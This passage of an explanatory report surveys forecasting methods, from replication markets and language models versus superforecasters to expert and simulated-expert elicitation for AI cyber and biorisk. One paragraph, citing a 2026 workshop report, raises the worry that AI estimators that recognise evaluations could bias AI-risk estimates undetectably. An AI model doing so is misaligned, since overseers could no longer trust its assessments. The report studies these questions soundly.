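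In the third round, the teams could tell strong claims from weak ones nearly as well as before, but their probabilities were less accurate. They may have carried over an outdated replication rate from earlier rounds. The Center for Open Science points out that there were also only 41 claims, and that they came from a different project, on health behavior.

The outdated rate can explain only a little, since forecasts that are ten points too high on average add 0.1² = 0.01 to a team's Brier score. The small number of claims matters more. For a team that forecasts 70% or 30% on every claim, luck would typically move the average score by about 0.03 in either direction, enough to put a mediocre team below 0.25 or a decent one above it. The published scores also somewhat overstate the teams' skill, because the Center reports each team's best set of forecasts, which it can identify only after seeing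 the outcomes. The Center has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own machine systems.

### People trading alongside bots

If people and machines make different mistakes, their combined forecasts could be more accurate than those of either alone. The Pennsylvania State team tried this in April 2023 by letting researchers trade in the same markets as its bots, which it had already trained on 402 actual replication outcomes.

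The 97 researchers traded on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were not yet public, five from each of six fields. They received the papers two days ahead, and each market ran for 12 hours. Each participant had $25 to trade on each claim and could keep the money from one randomly chosen market out of five. Each bot had $500 so it would not run out. The team also ran markets with only people for economics, sociology and psychology.

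*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* concludes that the mixed markets matched or beat the bots in most fields. The mixed markets' average error was lower in political science (0.39 against 0.48) but higher in marketing (0.49 against 0.43). These comparisons are very weak evidence because each field had only five claims.

The combined results are discouraging. The bots alone priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. The mixed markets were right about 16. On the 15 claims that also had a people-only market, the people got 9 right, the bots 8 and the mixed markets 7. Across all 30 claims, the final prices give Brier scores of 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the bots, almost the same as the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%.

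People can correct bots only if they trade on what they know. Most participants said they traded on their own beliefs about the claims, but some followed the price trend, which in a market that includes bots partly means following the bots. Others were confused or had no strategy, and in several markets some participants made no trades.

### Language models and superforecasters

On questions about world events, AI systems have caught up with people much faster. The main benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their strong records in past forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

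In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, whose Brier score of 0.101 was worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

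The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on.

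However, a contest that collects new human forecasts each season has reached a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

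Good Judgment's other objection is that a model could score well on ForecastBench's market questions just by repeating the market price in its prompt. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

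The leaders did add something to the market prices they were given. Superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6, though the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 market questions. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which is a harder standard because that price is ten days newer. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than the price, while 442 were significantly worse. The copying objection is therefore a good reason to distrust most high scores on market questions, but it doesn't explain how the best system matched superforecasters who had seen the same prices.

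A forecaster can also be less accurate than a market and still add information to the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

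## Use of these methods in forecasting AI progress and risk

SCORE has had little documented influence on AI forecasting. The direct links are a recruiting drive, a proposal and the career of one researcher. More often, people who study AI risk use methods that are older than SCORE, or have found their own solutions to the same problems.

### Direct links to SCORE

Replication Markets recruited forecasters on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning, forecasting and the risks of AI. It sought about 500 people and offered over $100,000 in prizes in a post titled *Help the Replication Markets team spot reliable science, and win $$!* The organizers hoped for more than 80% accuracy, but the forecasts were later found to be 73% accurate on the 37 claims used to check them. The post shows that SCORE reached a community interested in AI, but not that it changed how anyone there forecasts AI.

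In 2020, Liu and colleagues on the team also proposed running replication markets on AI research. Traders could forecast whether a paper's shared code gives the published result when rerun, whether the method works on other data, or whether the main claim holds with both new code and new data. They could also forecast the replication rate of a whole field, such as natural language processing. Organizers would then test some of the claims, chosen at random or through a decision market. Conferences could use quick forecasts to decide which papers to reject early or check more closely. One major AI conference received more than 8,800 submissions that year.

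Liu and colleagues did not report a trial of the idea. Its value would depend on how much work it takes to test a claim. Rerunning shared code often takes little work, so a forecast saves little. They thought that reproducing a system on the scale of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was largely a theoretical possibility, so a market on it might never pay out. The proposal makes most sense for results in between, which an independent team could reproduce with a few weeks' work.

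Alexandru Marcoci worked on repliCATS and led the study of COVID-19 preprints before moving into AI risk research. He became a senior research associate in AI risk and foresight at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Clare Hall's *Dr. Alexandru Marcoci*. He is now an assistant professor there and has held a fellowship in the UK's technology ministry since 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*. An "A. Marcoci" co-authored the pilot study that supplied the starting figure for the first cyberattack estimates described below.

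### Estimating the steps of a cyberattack

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, use the same IDEA protocol as repliCATS to estimate AI risk. They cite the general literature on the protocol, so the shared method is not a sign of SCORE's influence. Fiona Fidler and Charles Twardy, who led SCORE's two human teams, had both co-authored a paper on IDEA by 2017, before the program began.

AI developers test whether their models can do dangerous things, but the scores don't measure how likely harm is. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the two for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company must create and install malware. They told experts that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. The experts then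 saw a task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and estimated the group's chance of success if it used a language model that could solve that task but none harder.

The experts did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. They had 15 minutes per task to read the material, make a private estimate, discuss it and revise. Of the 20 experts invited, seven finished, and the researchers removed the answers of two who had misread the question. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

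Much of that uncertainty came from a split between two discussion groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have modest skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought that solving puzzles would translate into little extra success, because puzzles are tidy, isolated problems and real malware development is messy.

Discussion slightly narrowed the gap between the two groups on the second and third tasks but widened it on the fourth. On that task, the three remaining members of the first group privately estimated 55%, 40% and 60%, then moved to 60%, 55% and 60% after talking. The two members of the other group went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Agreement within each group increased, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25. With only one group, the organizers would have seen close agreement and had no sign that it depended on who was in the group.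 Most SCORE claims had only one repliCATS group.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; cited by others as Barrett and colleagues) is a larger study that models whole attacks in nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of getting through each step, because the attacker has to get through all of them.

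Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business. The team approached 43 experts and nine agreed. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving lower and upper bounds for all 50 estimates. Superforecasters led a discussion between the two rounds. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's estimates and multiplied the values. This produced a range of possible losses, each based on a single expert's estimates.

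The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some answers looked careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same figure at all five capability levels.

The other eight scenarios needed far more estimates than the team could get from people, so it prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%, and these gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, its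 estimate of total harm is one-eighth as large. In the full ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the best AI of the time than without AI. Most of the inputs came from simulated experts, and one human reviewer checked them for implausible values, so the totals could be far too low. The nine humans' estimates may also have been too high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

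### Testing simulated experts without an answer key

Nobody can score a simulated expert's estimate of the chance that a hypothetical criminal with a hypothetical AI succeeds, because the true chance can't be observed. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) instead looked for properties that any reliable estimator should have. Fritz also co-authored the ransomware study.

A reliable estimator should do well on similar questions whose answers are known. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from other agents' scores. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points with the two leading models they tested, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the remaining scores.

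Its estimates should also improve with relevant evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and true scores was negative on two of the three benchmarks (−0.22 and −0.40). With full information it rose to 0.97 and 0.92.

Finally, they compared the panels with human experts. On the malware question, a panel using GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of the two human groups on average, while the human groups were 16.6 points apart. This is weak support for the panels, because matching one of two groups that disagree doesn't show which is right.

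These tests can expose a bad estimator, but an estimator that passes them may still do poorly on AI-risk questions. Estimating one benchmark score from about twenty others mostly means filling a gap in known data, whereas AI-risk questions concern systems more capable than any yet seen. On one benchmark, the panels' largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had been shown. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

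Five personas are not equivalent to five independent experts. On the ransomware questions, changing the persona moved first-round estimates by 2.4 points on average, while changing the underlying model moved them by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Adding a second model to such a panel would therefore be more informative than adding a sixth persona.

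Simulated panels make it easy to find and fix a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The question was about the $550,000, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the mistake in the experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. One panel's answers then came within 6% of the human median. When human experts misread the malware question, the team lost two of its seven participants.

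*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, raises a more basic worry about circularity. The AI systems that make the estimates are closely related to the systems being assessed. As AI systems become more capable and better at recognizing when they are part of an evaluation, their estimates of AI risk could become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

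### One broad question or many narrow ones

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that dividing an attack into steps produces narrow questions that are easier to answer and to connect to benchmarks, but that any explicit list of steps will leave out routes that an expert answering a broad question might have allowed for. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging about the inputs, but the test involved only one expert and did not check whether the model combines the inputs correctly.

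In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post presenting the SaferAI models, Fabien argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly for the annual damage. Multiplying fixed factors ignores how they affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defense. An expert who estimates the damage directly can take these effects into account.

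The team replied that experts had found narrow questions easier, and cited older research suggesting that people estimate better when a problem is broken up. It added that people answering a broad question may imagine quite different scenarios, and that a single overall estimate doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk or where a defense would help. But it conceded that combining the answers might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. If an attack has seven steps and the estimate for each is 10% too high, multiplying them gives a chance of success nearly double what it should be.

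The team had also said that experts reach agreement more easily on narrow questions. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that this disagreement is hidden when the organizers choose the model. The team answered that experts may disagree partly because they read the question differently, and that narrow questions reduce these differences in interpretation.

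Fabien has the stronger case on accuracy, at least until someone tests it. Many participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. The team has a good case for using the models to find weak points. It would like to ask experts both broad and detailed questions and use the broad answers to check the detailed ones, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay them.

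*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to reach that level after 2030, but they had already reached it when the researchers ran the test.

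### Forecasting questions that nobody can check in time

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resembles SCORE, though the two have no known connection. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. Many questions were about what would happen by 2100 and, like most SCORE claims, were not expected to have an outcome that could be used to reward forecasters.

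The Forecasting Research Institute's solution was reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote, had proposed it for topics where forecasts are hard to score objectively. If the other participants are well informed and trying to be accurate, a good way to predict their forecasts is to work out what the evidence supports. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants in the tournament could earn bonuses if they predicted others' views well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

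Surrogate scoring also relies on other people's forecasts, but forecasters report only their own beliefs, and the method corrects for errors in the stand-in outcome. Reciprocal scoring doesn't correct for these errors. A participant who thinks the risk is 5% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5% scores best by predicting 0.5%, so organizers have to ask for the participant's own view separately.

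Surrogate scoring would not have worked well here, because it needs many questions with a mix of outcomes to estimate how often its stand-in for the true outcome is wrong. Extinction questions are few, and nearly everyone answers far below 50%. The stand-in would be "no" every time, and organizers could not learn how often it misses a "yes". Reciprocal scoring works even for a single question but, like surrogate scoring, rewards forecasters for a mistake they all share.

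The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This is some evidence for lower estimates. But people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual view will predict the group badly, even if the view is correct. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were.

The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds about any of the risks, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed slow written exchanges, large teams of near-anonymous members and people's loyalty to their own side. One often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.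 The repliCATS groups, which were small and usually talked live, avoided some of these problems, though the malware study suggests that small groups can also agree too easily.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including some about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks.

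| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The four AI questions are closely related, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four separate mistakes. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The typical individual was no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending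 existing trends.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

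The tournament recorded what people thought in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks the same experts questions about AI, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel should produce outcomes sooner and will show whether experts revise their long-run views after a surprise like the Olympiad result.

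### Are probabilities the right tool?

Some critics think that subjective probabilities are the wrong way to describe the risk of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can check a probability of replication against hundreds of similar cases, but they have no past AI catastrophes to count. Even if humanity survives to 2100, that outcome would barely favor the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the experts' 3%, because the two forecasts put the chance of survival at 99.6% and 97%.

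Risk estimates also depend on how organizers ask for them. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but even a much smaller effect could explain the whole gap between 3% and 0.38%.

Definitions matter here as much as they did for replication. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The tournament's experts put the chance of catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at 20%. The two groups almost certainly defined "catastrophe" differently.

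Defenders of numerical estimates reply that assessments without numbers are vaguer and harder to criticize. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites nuclear power, where regulators published their first full probability estimates for reactor accidents in 1975. Critics attacked the report, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the report had found that much of the danger came from combinations of seemingly minor events, and such a combination caused the Three Mile Island accident that same year. Because the report stated its assumptions, other engineers were also able to correct them.

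The comparison has limits, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail and have records of how often valves and pumps break. Jackson and colleagues note that neither is true of general-purpose AI. They think rough models can still be useful when the same safeguard helps most in each of them, even if their estimates of total risk differ widely. That would support using the estimates to compare safeguards. It gives much less support to a rule that lets developers release any system whose estimated risk is below a fixed number, especially since models that cover only some scenarios will tend to underestimate the total.

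The case for using probabilities is strongest for cybercrime, because attacks are frequent and some of the inputs can be checked against records. Loss of human control over AI systems has no comparable history, so the case is weakest there. The SaferAI team accepts this and is taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.
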